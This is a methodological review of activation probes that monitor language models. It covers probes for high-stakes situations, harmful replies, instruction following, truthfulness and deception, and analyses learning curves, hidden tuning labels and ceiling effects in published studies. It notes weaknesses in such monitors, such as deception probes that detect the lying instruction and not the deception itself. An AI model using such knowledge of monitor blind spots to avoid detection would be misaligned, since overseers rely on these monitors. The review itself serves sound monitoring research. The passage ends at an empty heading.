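*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) reports learning curves for three things a monitor might look for: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. The probes read layer 32 of Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open-weight Google model. They score each token linearly and average the scores, giving more weight to tokens with higher scores.

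Four other language models wrote the training conversations. Under a general prompt they knew only the concept, and under a detailed prompt they also received a description of the kinds of conversation in the tests. Checkervarty trained probes on 10, 30, 80, 110, 170, 350 and 590 of these conversations, usually with eight random draws per size, and tested them on 14 distributions with 6,462 conversations in total. Averaged over the four generators, the AUROCs under the detailed prompt were:

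| Concept | 10 | 80 | 170 | 590 | Trained on the test distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Harmful | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 | at least 0.98 |
| Instruction | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

For the last column, Checkervarty used cross-validation to train and test the same kind of probe on each test distribution. With this training data, linear scoring of tokens reaches 0.98 on the instruction distributions, so an MLP could add at most 0.02. The instruction probe trained on 80 examples scores 0.71, but an MLP that scored 0.85 would not necessarily have found something nonlinear, since a linear probe can exceed that score with suitable training data. The 0.98 comes from a separate probe for each distribution. A single probe trained on 300 real examples from all six instruction distributions scored 0.969, which leaves at most 0.031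 for an MLP to add.

More examples don't always close the gap. With 590 general-prompt conversations, instruction probes scored only 0.71 on average, and those trained on Llama-3.3-70B's conversations peaked at 0.778 with 80 examples before falling to 0.712. This shortfall counts as estimation error as defined earlier, but correcting it requires different training data.

### Half-gain size

To compare curves with different starting points and ceilings, Checkervarty fitted each one with

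A(n) = L + (U − L)/(1 + (n/m)^(−k))

where A(n) is the AUROC with n examples, L is the floor from which the curve rises, U is the level it approaches, and k is its steepness. The remaining number, m, is the half-gain size. At n = m the fraction is ½ whatever the value of k, so the probe has made half of its eventual gain. The median half-gain size was 22 examples for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction following.

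A probe that has made only half the gain is still well short of a good one. Solving the formula for n shows that reaching a fraction f of the gain takes m × (f/(1 − f))^(1/k) examples. If k = 1, reaching 90% takes nine times as many examples as reaching half, which is 198 for m = 22 and 1,476 for m = 164. The largest training set in the study is far smaller than 1,476 examples.

When a learning curve is still rising, fitting this formula estimates U too imprecisely to treat the difference in U between a linear probe and an MLP as the representational gap. For example, a curve with L = 0.5, U = 0.95, m = 164 and k = 1 differs by less than 0.006 AUROC at all seven sizes from one with L = 0.5, U = 1.00, m = 215 and k = 0.9. Checkervarty puts the standard error of the gain between neighbouring sizes at 0.005 to 0.01, so nobody could distinguish these curves using the data, even though they differ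 by 0.05 in the limit. An MLP is more likely than a linear probe to be still improving at 590 examples, so its U would usually be harder to estimate.

Checkervarty acknowledges that the 95% interval for m spans more than a factor of ten on a third of the curves that rise noticeably. Medians over many curves are more reliable than any single fit, and the order of the concepts held on three smaller language models. Across 383 curves, the concept and test distribution together accounted for 42–45% of the variance in log m, while the generator, the probed model and the prompt together accounted for less than 10%.

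### Why instruction probes need more examples

The instruction tests cover six kinds of conversation, such as unjustified refusals, answers that contradict a supplied source, and replies that answer an earlier question again. The tests for the other two concepts cover four kinds each. Checkervarty asked whether instruction following is harder to learn within each kind, or whether examples of one kind help less with the others.

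For each test distribution, Checkervarty trained probes on three sets of generated examples: only the matching kind, the whole mixture, and the mixture without the matching kind. With only the matching kind, the median half-gain size was 11 examples for instruction and 7 for each of the other concepts. With the whole mixture, the median was 117 for instruction, 18 for harmful replies and 8 for high-stakes situations.

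| Concept | Mixture ÷ matching kind, half-gain size | Share of gain kept without the matching kind | AUROC on other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 5.3 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Harmful | 2.1 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| High-stakes | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

A ratio of 1 in the first column means any kind of example is as useful as the matching kind. If other kinds were useless, the ratio would equal the number of kinds. The ratio for instruction is close to its maximum of six, while the ratio for high-stakes is close to 1 despite its four kinds, so the number of kinds alone can't explain the difference.

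Checkervarty calls this effect coverage and calculates its share on a logarithmic scale. With the mixture, the half-gain size for instruction is 0.99 log₁₀ units larger than for the other concepts. With only the matching kind, the difference is 0.21, so coverage accounts for (0.99 − 0.21)/0.99, or 79%, of the 0.99 difference. On real examples the share is 66%. These percentages are based on three concepts, and the ratio for a single distribution can be uncertain by a factor of ten.

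The last column of the table also gives a way to plan a training set. If T is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others, and K is the number of kinds, Checkervarty estimates the ratio in the first column as

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

which is 1 when transfer is perfect and K when the probe can only guess on other kinds. For instruction this gives 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.20 = 3, somewhat below the measured ratio. The estimate was within a factor of two on 12 of 14 distributions with real examples and on 8 of 13 with generated ones.

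The observed gap between linear and MLP probes can change with the dataset even when the number of training examples stays the same, because datasets differ in coverage. If 80 examples are spread over six kinds that don't help each other, the probes get about 13 per kind and are still on the steep part of their learning curves. If examples of each kind help with all the others, both probes may already be close to their limits. Coverage may also explain why truth probes, discussed in the next section, can do well with ten examples per dataset when there are many datasets.

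An MLP could in principle learn a separate rule for each kind of conversation, using different hidden units. Checkervarty tested only one type of probe, so it is unclear whether an MLP would then need more or fewer examples than the linear probe.

### Labels used for early stopping

Checkervarty trained each probe for up to 200 passes through its training examples and used a development set to decide when to stop. The development sets were much larger than the smallest training sets, with 1,908 labelled conversations for high-stakes situations, 290 for harmful replies and 404 for instruction following. They were also real conversations from the same sources as the tests. A probe "trained on 10 examples" therefore depended on at least 300 labelled examples, most of them closer to the test data than the 10 it was trained on.

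The curves span a much smaller relative increase in labels when the development sets are counted. The number of training examples rises 59-fold, from 10 to 590. The total number of labels rises from 1,918 to 2,498 for high-stakes situations, a factor of 1.3, and from 300 to 880 for harmful replies, a factor of 2.9. Synthetic labels are cheaper than real ones, so a study should report the training and development counts separately, not only their total.

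A development label used only to stop training contributes less to a probe than a training label does, and the online code limits how much the development set can contribute. To reproduce an early-stopped probe, the receiver needs the ten training labels and the number of the checkpoint the sender chose out of 200. Sending that number takes at most log₂ 200 = 7.6 bits, while ten yes-or-no labels take at most 10. The development set can therefore contribute almost as much information to the finished probe as the training set. If the researcher also used it to choose among ten settings, the limit would be log₂ 2,000, or about 11 bits, which is more than the training labels can carry.

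Labels used to choose a checkpoint matter more when the checkpoints differ more in performance, so leaving these labels out of the training-set count could favour a flexible probe. With ten training examples, a regularized linear probe may change little after the first few passes, so the stopping point hardly matters. An MLP can keep changing its hidden units to fit those ten examples and lose accuracy on other data. Suppose the linear probe's AUROC peaks at 0.78 and ends at 0.76, while the MLP's peaks at 0.80 and ends at 0.70. With a large development set to find the peaks, the MLP leads by 0.02. Without one, it trails by 0.06. A paper that reported only "ten examples" in both cases would omit the development set, which caused the reversal.

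The linear probe could also have the advantage, if it has no penalty and the MLP has strong weight decay. In either case, the curve is fair only if the labels used to decide when to stop training come from the stated budget, as Kantamneni and colleagues' validation labels did, or if the experimenter fixes the number of training passes before seeing the data.

The missing labels do not undermine Checkervarty's main comparison. Harmful replies had the smallest development set but the same median half-gain size as high-stakes situations. Instruction had a larger development set than harmful replies but needed far more training examples. In a separate experiment, Checkervarty trained probes on the real conversations, used generated ones to decide when to stop, and again found that instruction probes were the slowest to improve. The example counts do not carry over, however, so someone who has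 only 80 labelled conversations in total should not expect the scores that these probes reached with 80 training examples.

### One to ten positives

A developer may have thousands of harmless examples and only a few confirmed cases of misbehaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) studied this situation in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, first presented at a 2025 workshop. They used spam emails on Gemma-2-9B and dishonest answers on Llama-3.3-70B, and trained probes with 1 to 10 positive examples and either an equal number of negatives or all available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty).

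They did not use a validation set to choose settings, reasoning that someone with only a handful of positives could not spare any for validation. The linear probes were logistic regressions with a fixed L2 penalty and extra weight on the rarer class. Adding negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. These averages cover only the five probes with the highest AUROC in this range, so they may not apply to a probe chosen in advance. With 50 to 150 positives, the same five probes gained 0.000 on spam and 0.007 on honesty.

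The constructed case with two round clouds suggests why extra negatives give only a limited gain. The difference-of-means probe estimates one average from p positives and another from q negatives. Sampling noise adds σ²d(1/p + 1/q)/4 to the squared length of its weights. With equal numbers this is σ²d/(2p), and with unlimited negatives it falls to σ²d/(4p), the same as with twice as many examples of each class. Extra negatives therefore help at most as much as doubling the balanced sample. With |μ| = 2, σ = 1, d = 4,096 and five positives, going from 5 to 1,750 negatives raises the AUROC from 0.61 to 0.65. Doubling the sample helps much less where the learning curve is flat than where it is steep, which would explain the tiny gains with 50 or more positives.

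Tyagi and Heimersheim also used another language model to double the number of spam examples with synthetic ones. This raised AUROC by 0.026, about the same gain as from doubling the real ones. Increasing the number tenfold or twentyfold made performance worse, probably because the probes began to learn the style of the generated emails.

The benefit of extra negatives was less clear on unfamiliar data. On text-message spam, with 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 0.031.

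Fixed settings avoid hidden tuning labels, but other choices can still depend on earlier experiments. Tyagi and Heimersheim, for example, took Gemma's layer 20 from Kantamneni and colleagues, whose experiments used many more labels. Tyagi and Heimersheim also report results with the penalty tuned by cross-validation. They state that the number of positives on those curves excludes the examples used for tuning. A point at three positives therefore doesn't show how a probe would perform for a developer who has only three.

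They did not trace a learning curve for an MLP either. If they had added an MLP with fixed settings, the comparison would have depended on how well those settings suited so few positive examples.

### A reversal between ways of combining tokens

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) show that the ranking of simpler and more elaborate probes can change with the amount of training data. They trained probes on up to about 8,000 synthetic examples, using activations from Llama-3.3-70B. A mean probe, which averages the linear scores of all tokens, did best on small training sets. With more data, two other designs overtook it: a softmax probe, which gives more weight to tokens with high scores, and an attention probe, which learns the token weights separately.

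The number of parameters can't fully explain this reversal. The attention probe has two lists of 8,192 weights, but the softmax probe has one, like the mean probe. One possible explanation is that the softmax probe relies heavily on a few tokens, so errors in its weights affect the result more than they do in the mean probe, which averages over the whole conversation. Training differences may also have contributed. McKenzie and colleagues stopped the softmax probe after 10 passes without improvement, but let the mean and attention probes continue for 50. They tuned each design separately and warn that a more extensive search could change the rankings.

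They also measured how much a probe gains from a few examples of the traffic it will monitor. After training the probe on synthetic data, they trained it for 20 more passes on labelled examples from the development sets. As few as 32 of these examples improved performance significantly. Training on synthetic data first still helped with 256 development examples, but it helped less as the number of examples grew. The result for 32 examples measures adaptation, because the probe had already learned from thousands of synthetic examples. An MLP added to this experiment would need the same synthetic training as the linear probe, or the comparison would confuse the effect of architecture with the effect of earlier training.

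### Linear and MLP probes on the same safety data

Other studies do run both kinds of probe on the same safety data. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines guardrail probes whose alarm threshold stops working properly when developers update the underlying language model. It tests whether only linear probes have this problem by training an MLP with one hidden layer on the same activations. The MLP's AUROC changed by at most 0.0079 after an update in all nine settings tested, but its threshold failed much as the linear probe's did, and resetting the threshold fixed the problem for both probes.

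The MLP had to use the layer chosen for the linear probe. This is reasonable for testing whether the failure also occurs in an MLP, but it would put the MLP at a disadvantage if the probes' scores were compared. The 0.0079 is a change in the MLP's own results, not a difference between the two probes.

*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tests MLPs more fairly. It proposes a classifier that adds products of activation coordinates to a linear probe, and compares it with logistic regression and with MLPs that have about as many parameters as the new classifier. It chooses the linear probe's settings on validation data and searches for each MLP's settings separately.

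Their smallest "MLP" is a single linear layer with no nonlinearity, trained in PyTorch, while the logistic regression comes from scikit-learn. Both probes can represent the same functions, so a systematic difference between their scores must come from training or tuning. If the linear layer, the nonlinear MLP and the logistic regression were all retuned at each training-set size, the linear layer's learning curve would show how much of the observed gap at each size comes from the training method.

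## Truth probes: fixed MLP recipes against linear baselines

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained one of the first truth probes, a small MLP that uses a language model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. They called the method SAPLMA, for Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations. They did not compare the MLP with a linear probe or tune its settings, but other researchers have since reused those settings, even for linear probes.

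### The original recipe

SAPLMA's MLP has three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 ReLU units. With input dimension d = 4,096, it has 1,090,049 parameters, nearly all of them in the first layer. Azaria and Mitchell trained it with the Adam optimizer for five epochs (passes through the training data).

Their dataset has 6,084 statements: 1,458 about cities, 1,200 about companies, 1,008 about animals, 930 about chemical elements, 876 about inventions and 612 about general science. They held out each topic in turn and trained on the other five, which left 4,626 to 5,472 training statements. They repeated each run with three sets of initial weights and averaged the accuracies.

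For comparison, they trained the same network on sentence embeddings from BERT, an older language model. They also prompted the probed model, OPT-6.7B, to judge each statement, and compared the probabilities it gave to a statement after "It is true that" and "It is false that". SAPLMA reached 71% accuracy on OPT-6.7B, while none of these baselines exceeded 56%. So the activations were a better guide to truth than the embeddings or the model's own answers, but none of the baselines tests whether the probe needed its hidden layers.

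A linear baseline would also have needed regularization, because a linear probe on 4,096 coordinates could probably memorize 5,472 statements.

Azaria and Mitchell varied only the layer. Average accuracy on OPT-6.7B ranged from 64.5% at the last layer to 71.0% at layer 20, and the 71% in their abstract matches the best of the five layers they tested. This 6.5-point spread is larger than many of the linear-versus-MLP gaps discussed so far, so using the best layer for only one of the probes can easily distort a comparison.

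In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) describe how later work moved from this MLP to linear classifiers, and they find the evidence for a linear representation of truth compelling. A high score from a linear probe shows that much of the truth signal is linear. We need to train both probes well on the same data to find out whether an MLP could extract more of that signal from the same activations.

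### One recipe for two probes

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, reused SAPLMA to test whether language models still separate true from false statements after typos, translation or unusual word order. They kept the three hidden layers and the five epochs, and trained with a learning rate of 0.01 and no weight decay. They also trained a linear probe with exactly the same procedure. But equal settings can still affect the two probes unequally:

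| Setting | Value for both probes | How it could move the gap (MLP minus linear) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.01 | Down if large steps switch off the MLP's hidden units, up if they saturate the linear probe |
| Weight decay | None | Down if the MLP overfits more, up if the linear probe needed a heavy penalty |
| Epochs | 5 | Down if the MLP learns more slowly, up if stopping early spares it from overfitting |
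| Layer | Best of six, chosen separately for each probe | Up if the MLP's scores are noisier and so benefit more from luck |
| Cross-validation | Six folds with topics mixed | Either way |

A learning rate of 0.01 is large for activations with 4,096 coordinates. Adam's first step moves each weight by about the learning rate, so if the coordinates have a typical size of 1, that step can change the linear probe's score by about 40. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid (the function that turns a score into a probability) returns exactly 1 for any score above about 17. The gradient for such an example is zero, so training on it can't correct a mistake. AUROC also treats all such examples as ties.

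The linear probe may have been stuck at an AUROC of 0.5 on the two Gemma-3 models. Haller and colleagues fitted a line for each model and dataset to measure how fast each probe's AUROC fell as the statements became less like ordinary text. Seven of the linear probe's eight Gemma-3 slopes are 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00, which suggests either a perfectly robust representation or a probe stuck at 0.5. The MLP's slopes on the same models and datasets run from −0.44 to 0.29, which makes a stuck probe more likely. The published code for the two probes doesn't rescale the activations, so large activations could have saturated the linear probe, but it is unclear why they wouldn't have affected the MLP in the same way.

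If the linear probe got stuck, an MLP with an AUROC of 0.9 would beat it by 0.4, but that gap would not be evidence about how Gemma stores truth. Haller and colleagues drew no conclusion from the gap, and their finding that the truth signal degrades also rests on the Llama and OLMo models, where both probes worked. But someone who reused their code to test for linearity could be badly misled.

The number of epochs doesn't determine the amount of training either. Each fold of SAPLMA's dataset has about 5,070 training statements, so five epochs take 795 steps in batches of 32 but only 50 in batches of 512. On a dataset a tenth of the size, the same recipe gives about a tenth as many steps, which could undertrain a probe, especially an MLP.

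Mixing topics across folds could lower or raise an MLP's test accuracy. For most topics, the dataset pairs each true statement with a false one about the same thing, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" and "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Random folds often put one in the training set and the other in the test set. An MLP that gives similar statements the same label would then get the test statement wrong, but one that had learned hydrogen's atomic number from the training statement would get it right.

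Haller and colleagues retrained their probes on the altered statements, which helps separate a probe's failures from the language model's. They cite Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that SAPLMA's classifiers failed on negated statements. When Haller and colleagues both trained and tested probes on negated statements, AUROC did not fall. They conclude that the failure came from the trained probe, not the activations.

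### A gain of 0.037 on medical questions

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, September 2026) directly compares linear and MLP probes. They paired each of 500 medical exam questions with a right and a wrong answer, then had a language model rewrite every pair in four registers (textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial). They trained probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions, or 800 statements, and tested them on the other 100 questions in all four registers. They did this for four language models, which makes 16 conditions.

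The MLP's AUROC was on average 0.037 higher than the linear probe's. The two probes' 95% confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of the 16 conditions. Mishra and colleagues conclude that a nonlinear classifier "extracts no meaningful additional signal" beyond a linear one.

The average of 0.037 and the count of 15 come from different tests. The average is for the 100 held-out questions. The count comes from an earlier version of the evaluation, which tested the three unfamiliar registers on all 500 questions, including rewritten versions of the 400 used for training. The average gain in that version was 0.023. Mishra and colleagues do not give the number of overlapping intervals for the newer test.

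An average gain of 0.037 is also not obviously negligible. When the same paper compares the linear probe with asking the language model directly whether an answer is correct, it counts a lead of 0.04 on Gemma-3-4B as a win for the probe.

Neither probe's penalty was tuned, and better settings could have raised either probe's score. The linear probe was a scikit-learn logistic regression with the default penalty setting, C = 1.0. The MLP had 128 hidden units, a penalty of α = 0.001, and early stopping. If it also came from scikit-learn, as the name α suggests, the linear probe's penalty was a thousand times the MLP's on the library's scale. With early stopping, the MLP learned from 720 statements and used another 80 to decide when to stop. An accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 5 points on 80 statements, so the stopping time was probably rather random.

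### The linear probe's layer

The MLP also had to use the layer where the linear probe did best on textbook statements. This restriction makes sense for testing whether truth is linear at that layer, but it can mislead about whether truth is linear in the language model as a whole, because picking the layer with the highest linear score favors layers where an MLP has little left to add. Suppose a middle layer holds two features whose product indicates truth, and a later layer stores that product along a single direction. The linear probe will do best at the later layer, and an MLP tested there will show no gain, even though the same MLP might have done as well or better at the middle layer.

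Mishra and colleagues picked the linear probe's layer on the test statements themselves, which inflates its score. They tried every second layer, 13 to 17 layers per model. If 16 layers were equally good, with standard errors of 0.03 and a correlation of 0.9 between their errors, the best would look 0.017 better than it was. The MLP would share only part of this inflation, so the observed gap would be too small by up to 0.017. They call the choice of layer stable because typically eight layers had intervals that overlapped with the best layer's. This suggests that the exact layer matters little for the linear probe on familiar data, but having many nearly equal candidates also makes it likely that the top score is partly due to chance.

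On unfamiliar registers, the linear probe's AUROC fell by an average of 0.160 when the researchers used the layer that was best on textbook statements, but by only 0.095 when they picked the best layer for each register. This difference of 0.065 is larger than the MLP's gain, and the MLP might have benefited just as much from the same choice of layers.

A fair comparison would use validation data to choose a layer for each probe, then report both probes' scores at both layers. Comparing the probes at their own chosen layers would show which is the better detector, and comparing them at the same layer would show whether nonlinearity helps there.

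### Overlapping intervals and paired tests

Mishra and colleagues themselves state that overlapping intervals do not show that two conditions are equal. Each interval describes the uncertainty of one probe's score, but comparing probes requires the uncertainty of the difference between their scores on the same statements. If the test set happens to contain many easy statements, both scores will be too high, and subtracting one from the other largely cancels the error.

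Let σ_L and σ_M be the standard errors of the linear and MLP scores, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The standard error of the difference is

√(σ_L² + σ_M² − 2ρσ_Lσ_M).

For example, the linear probe's AUROC on Llama-3-8B's textbook statements is 0.80, with an interval from 0.74 to 0.86 and thus a standard error of about 0.03. If the MLP's interval is equally wide, the intervals will overlap unless the scores differ by more than 0.12. But if the correlation between the two scores is ρ = 0.9, the standard error of their difference is only 0.013, and a gain of 0.037 is 2.8 standard errors from zero. If ρ = 0.5, that standard error is 0.03, and the same gain could easily be due to chance. The paper reports the intervals but not the correlation, so we can't tell which case applies.

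A paired bootstrap accounts for the correlation without having to estimate it separately:

1. Save both probes' scores for every test statement.
2. Draw 100 questions at random from the 100 test questions, allowing repeats, and take both the right and the wrong answer for each.
3. Compute both AUROCs on this sample and subtract the linear one from the MLP's.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is a confidence interval for the gap.

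Mishra and colleagues already resample whole questions this way, but for one probe at a time. The paired version would need only the saved scores. To test the average gain of 0.037, they should use the same questions for all 16 conditions in each resample and average the 16 differences. The conditions share their 100 questions, so treating them as 16 independent experiments would exaggerate the evidence.

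This procedure keeps the two trained probes fixed, so its interval leaves out the variation from training. A different random seed or a different 80 statements for early stopping could change the MLP's score. To include that variation, the researcher would also resample the training questions and retrain both probes each time, keeping copies of the same question on one side of the early-stopping split. The researcher also has to choose the layer using only training data, or repeat the choice for each resample.

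A paired interval that includes zero wouldn't show that nothing nonlinear remains. To show that any gain from the MLP is negligible, the researcher has to choose a threshold in advance, perhaps 0.01, and then find that the whole interval lies below it. Even then, the result would apply only to this MLP with these settings and 720 training statements.

### A linear probe that gained more than the MLP

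The MLP's gain may also reflect a weak linear baseline. Mishra and colleagues tested a difference-of-means probe, the linear rule from the constructed case, at the same layer as the logistic regression. On clinical notes, whose style differs most from that of the textbook statements, it outperformed the logistic regression on all four language models, by 0.070 on average.

The table shows AUROCs averaged over the four models in the earlier evaluation. The logistic regression averages match those the paper reports elsewhere for the best layer in each condition, but the difference-of-means probe had to use the layer chosen on textbook statements.

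| Register | Logistic regression | Difference of means | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.780 | 0.754 | 0.807 |
| Patient | 0.755 | 0.723 | 0.766 |
| Clinical note | 0.704 | 0.731 | 0.743 |
| Colloquial | 0.723 | 0.690 | 0.738 |

The MLP's largest lead over logistic regression is 0.039, on clinical notes. Difference of means, also a linear probe, trails the MLP by only 0.012 there, so at least 0.027 of the lead over logistic regression doesn't require a nonlinear explanation. On the other three registers, logistic regression is the stronger linear probe, and the MLP leads it by 0.011 to 0.027.

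The mathematics of the constructed case implies that with balanced classes, as here, logistic regression turns into the difference of means as its L2 penalty grows. If the difference of means generalizes better, the penalty was more likely too weak than too strong. Mishra and colleagues instead suggest that the penalty made logistic regression rely too heavily on the textbook style, and that the difference of means did better because it has no penalty.

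The logistic regression's probabilities support this. A strong penalty keeps them close to 0.5, but in several conditions nearly all of them were close to 0 or 1. As in the constructed case, a lightly penalized probe can put large weights on directions in which its training activations hardly vary, and it will rank clinical notes less well if their activations do vary in those directions. The difference of means is less prone to this problem because it ignores how much the activations vary in each direction.

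If the penalty was too strong, weakening it should raise the logistic regression's AUROC on clinical notes, and if it was too weak, strengthening it should bring the AUROC up toward that of the difference of means. Refitting the logistic regression at a range of penalties takes little compute and would show which explanation is right. It would also give the MLP a stronger baseline.

However, the difference of means isn't always the safer choice. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared it with logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using an L2 penalty of 10 on standardized activations. Logistic regression was better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations but worse at detecting sycophancy. A study that reports only one of these probes may therefore credit an MLP with a gain that the other probe would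 also have achieved.

In the medical study, part of both kinds of probe's scores may also come from answer length rather than truth. The language model that rewrote the answers tended to make the correct ones longer, and a classifier that used only word count had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.77 on the held-out questions. An MLP could score higher on such data by making better use of length.

### Ten examples from each of 41 datasets

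The medical study used 800 training statements, so its MLP may have needed more data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained linear truth probes on a much larger pool. They collected 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task, from trivia questions to summaries, then trained on 41 and tested on the other eight, which involved different tasks. Most of their experiments used Llama-2-7B-chat.

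One study tested whether a single linear boundary separates true from false across tasks. A logistic regression trained on one dataset of common misconceptions was 82% accurate on that dataset but only 54% on the eight test datasets. After training on all 41 training datasets, logistic regression reached 69% on the test datasets and a difference-of-means probe reached 70%.

Training on 10 examples from each dataset (410 in total) gave accuracy comparable to training on 800 from each (up to 32,800 in total). Liu and colleagues suggest that linear probes don't need much data.

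Linearity alone can't explain the result. The probes read the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. Each output has 128 numbers, so selecting one head for each training dataset gives a probe up to 5,248 inputs. A linear probe with that many inputs can memorize 410 random labels. In the constructed case, where noise was equally strong in every direction, a linear probe's accuracy rose by 0.20 when the number of labels increased from 100 to 1,000. The real activations must therefore have a more favorable structure, or something else must have contributed to the learning.

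The choice of heads partly explains this result. Liu and colleagues trained a preliminary probe on each of the model's 1,024 heads and kept those that scored best on validation sets of 100 examples per dataset. This selection used 4,100 validation labels, ten times the number in the smallest training set. The figure of "10 examples per dataset" excludes these validation labels, just as the training-set sizes in the monitoring study exclude the development sets.

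An improvement may also have gone undetected because all eight test datasets came from unfamiliar tasks, where the difference between tasks can limit accuracy more than the number of examples does. When Liu and colleagues added training examples from the test datasets, logistic regression rose to 79%, while the difference of means reached only 72%. Logistic regression, the more adaptable probe, thus did better on familiar datasets but slightly worse on unfamiliar tasks. An MLP might show the same pattern when compared with linear probes.

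Liu and colleagues did not test an MLP, so we can't apply the finding about 10 examples to one. At 410 examples their linear probe had nearly stopped improving, but an MLP might still have been improving quickly. A fair comparison could therefore require extra examples even if they don't help the linear probe.

The selected heads would also put an MLP at a disadvantage, because they were chosen using linear probes. If truth depended on the product of two features, a linear probe would fail on a head that carried only those features, so the head would be excluded from the MLP's input. An MLP needs its own search over heads, just as it needed its own layer in the medical study.

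Fine-tuning the whole language model to judge truth hints at what a more flexible classifier might gain. The fine-tuned model did worse on new tasks than the linear probes when trained on one task, but much better, at 78%, when trained on all the training tasks. The extra variety helped the more flexible method more, although fine-tuning changes the activations and an MLP probe does not. When Liu and colleagues applied their original logistic regression to the fine-tuned model's activations without retraining it, accuracy rose from 69% to 75%. A linear probe could thus get much of the improvement from the changed activations, so the 78% doesn't measure how much an MLP could have read from the original ones.

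## Deception probes: near-perfect scores that leave nothing to compare

Unlike a truth probe, a deception probe is meant to detect whether the language model was trying to mislead. Researchers usually train it on responses that a model wrote under instructions to be honest or to lie. Such responses can be very easy to tell apart. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained linear and MLP probes on responses from four models in Google's Gemma 3 family, and both kinds were almost perfect on all four. Kumar takes the tie as a sign of "negligible nonlinear structure", but scores this close to the maximum can't support that conclusion or show that both probes were well trained.

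### Two probes at the ceiling

Kumar's main dataset has 1,000 factual questions. Each language model answered every question twice, with a different system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) each time. One prompt asked for honesty and the other for a false answer. Of the 2,000 responses, 1,200 went into the training set and 400 each into the validation and test sets. The probes use the activation at the last token of the response.

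| Model | Activation width (d) | Linear, AUROC | MLP, AUROC | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1,152 | 0.999 | 1.000 | +0.001 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2,560 | 0.998 | 0.999 | +0.001 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3,840 | 0.999 | 0.998 | −0.001 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 1.000 | 0.999 | −0.001 |

Kumar tuned the linear probe more than the MLP. The linear probe's L2 penalty was chosen from four values by three-fold cross-validation, separately at every layer. The MLP had one fixed setting: 256 hidden units, 30% dropout, a learning rate of 0.001, and early stopping after five epochs without improvement in validation AUROC. Kumar also used the linear probe's best layer for the MLP. On the 27B model, this MLP has 1.38 million parameters and only 1,200 training examples, so a single untested setting could easily have been a poor one.

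The gaps in the table are too small to interpret. A test set with 200 honest and 200 deceptive responses contains 40,000 honest-deceptive pairs, and a probe with an AUROC of 0.998 ranks 80 of them wrongly. A single deceptive response that scores below 40 honest ones lowers the AUROC by 0.001, which is the size of every gap in the table. Kumar's 95% interval for the linear probe on the 4B model is 0.996 to 1.000, so the standard error is about 0.001. Separating 0.998 from 0.999 by two standard errors would take about eight times as many test responses if the two probes' errors were independent, and fewer if they were correlated.

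This is a ceiling effect, in which good and bad probes get nearly the same score because the task is easy. Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed in each class, and let t be the distance from a class average to the midpoint, in standard deviations. The AUROC is then Φ(√2·t). If poor settings reduce t by 20%, the AUROC on a hard task with t = 1 falls from 0.921 to 0.871. On an easy task with t = 3, it falls from 0.99999 to 0.9997, a drop too small to notice.

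Kumar argues that the results do not depend on the penalty, because the scores are high at almost every layer, the MLP agrees with the linear probe, and the bootstrap intervals are narrow. We would expect all three on any sufficiently easy task. The bootstrap resamples test responses, so, as in the medical study, its intervals leave out the variation from training.

Since the linear probe scores at least 0.998, even a perfect MLP could add only about 0.002, so someone who only wants to separate these two kinds of response doesn't need one. But the language model could also store deception in a nonlinear form that we couldn't detect from these scores. Suppose the label is the product of two coordinates, as in the constructed case, and a third coordinate equals the label. Both probes can score 1 by using the third coordinate, even though only the MLP could do better than chance without it.

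### An easier cue than deception

In Kumar's data, the system prompt may supply such a shortcut, because the activation at the last token can carry information about everything before it. Kumar found that between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" responses contained the correct answer. The linear probe did about as well on these failed lies as on successful ones, with AUROCs of 0.999 for failed lies and 0.998 for successful ones on the 4B model, and 0.998 and 1.000 on the 27B model. Kumar acknowledges that the probe detects the deceptive instruction, whether or not the model goes on to deceive. The wording of the responses doesn't reveal the instruction, since a classifier that used only their words scored between 0.48 and 0.56.

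A harder task on the same activations would hold the system prompt constant. On the 27B model, 616 of the 1,000 responses to the deceptive prompt avoided the correct answer and 384 did not. Probes trained to separate these two groups could not rely on the instruction, and an MLP would probably have room to do better than a linear probe. The labels would need cleaning first, because Kumar's check requires an exact string match and in one case counted "World War II" as a lie when the expected answer was "WWII".

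### Ties that break under a change of style

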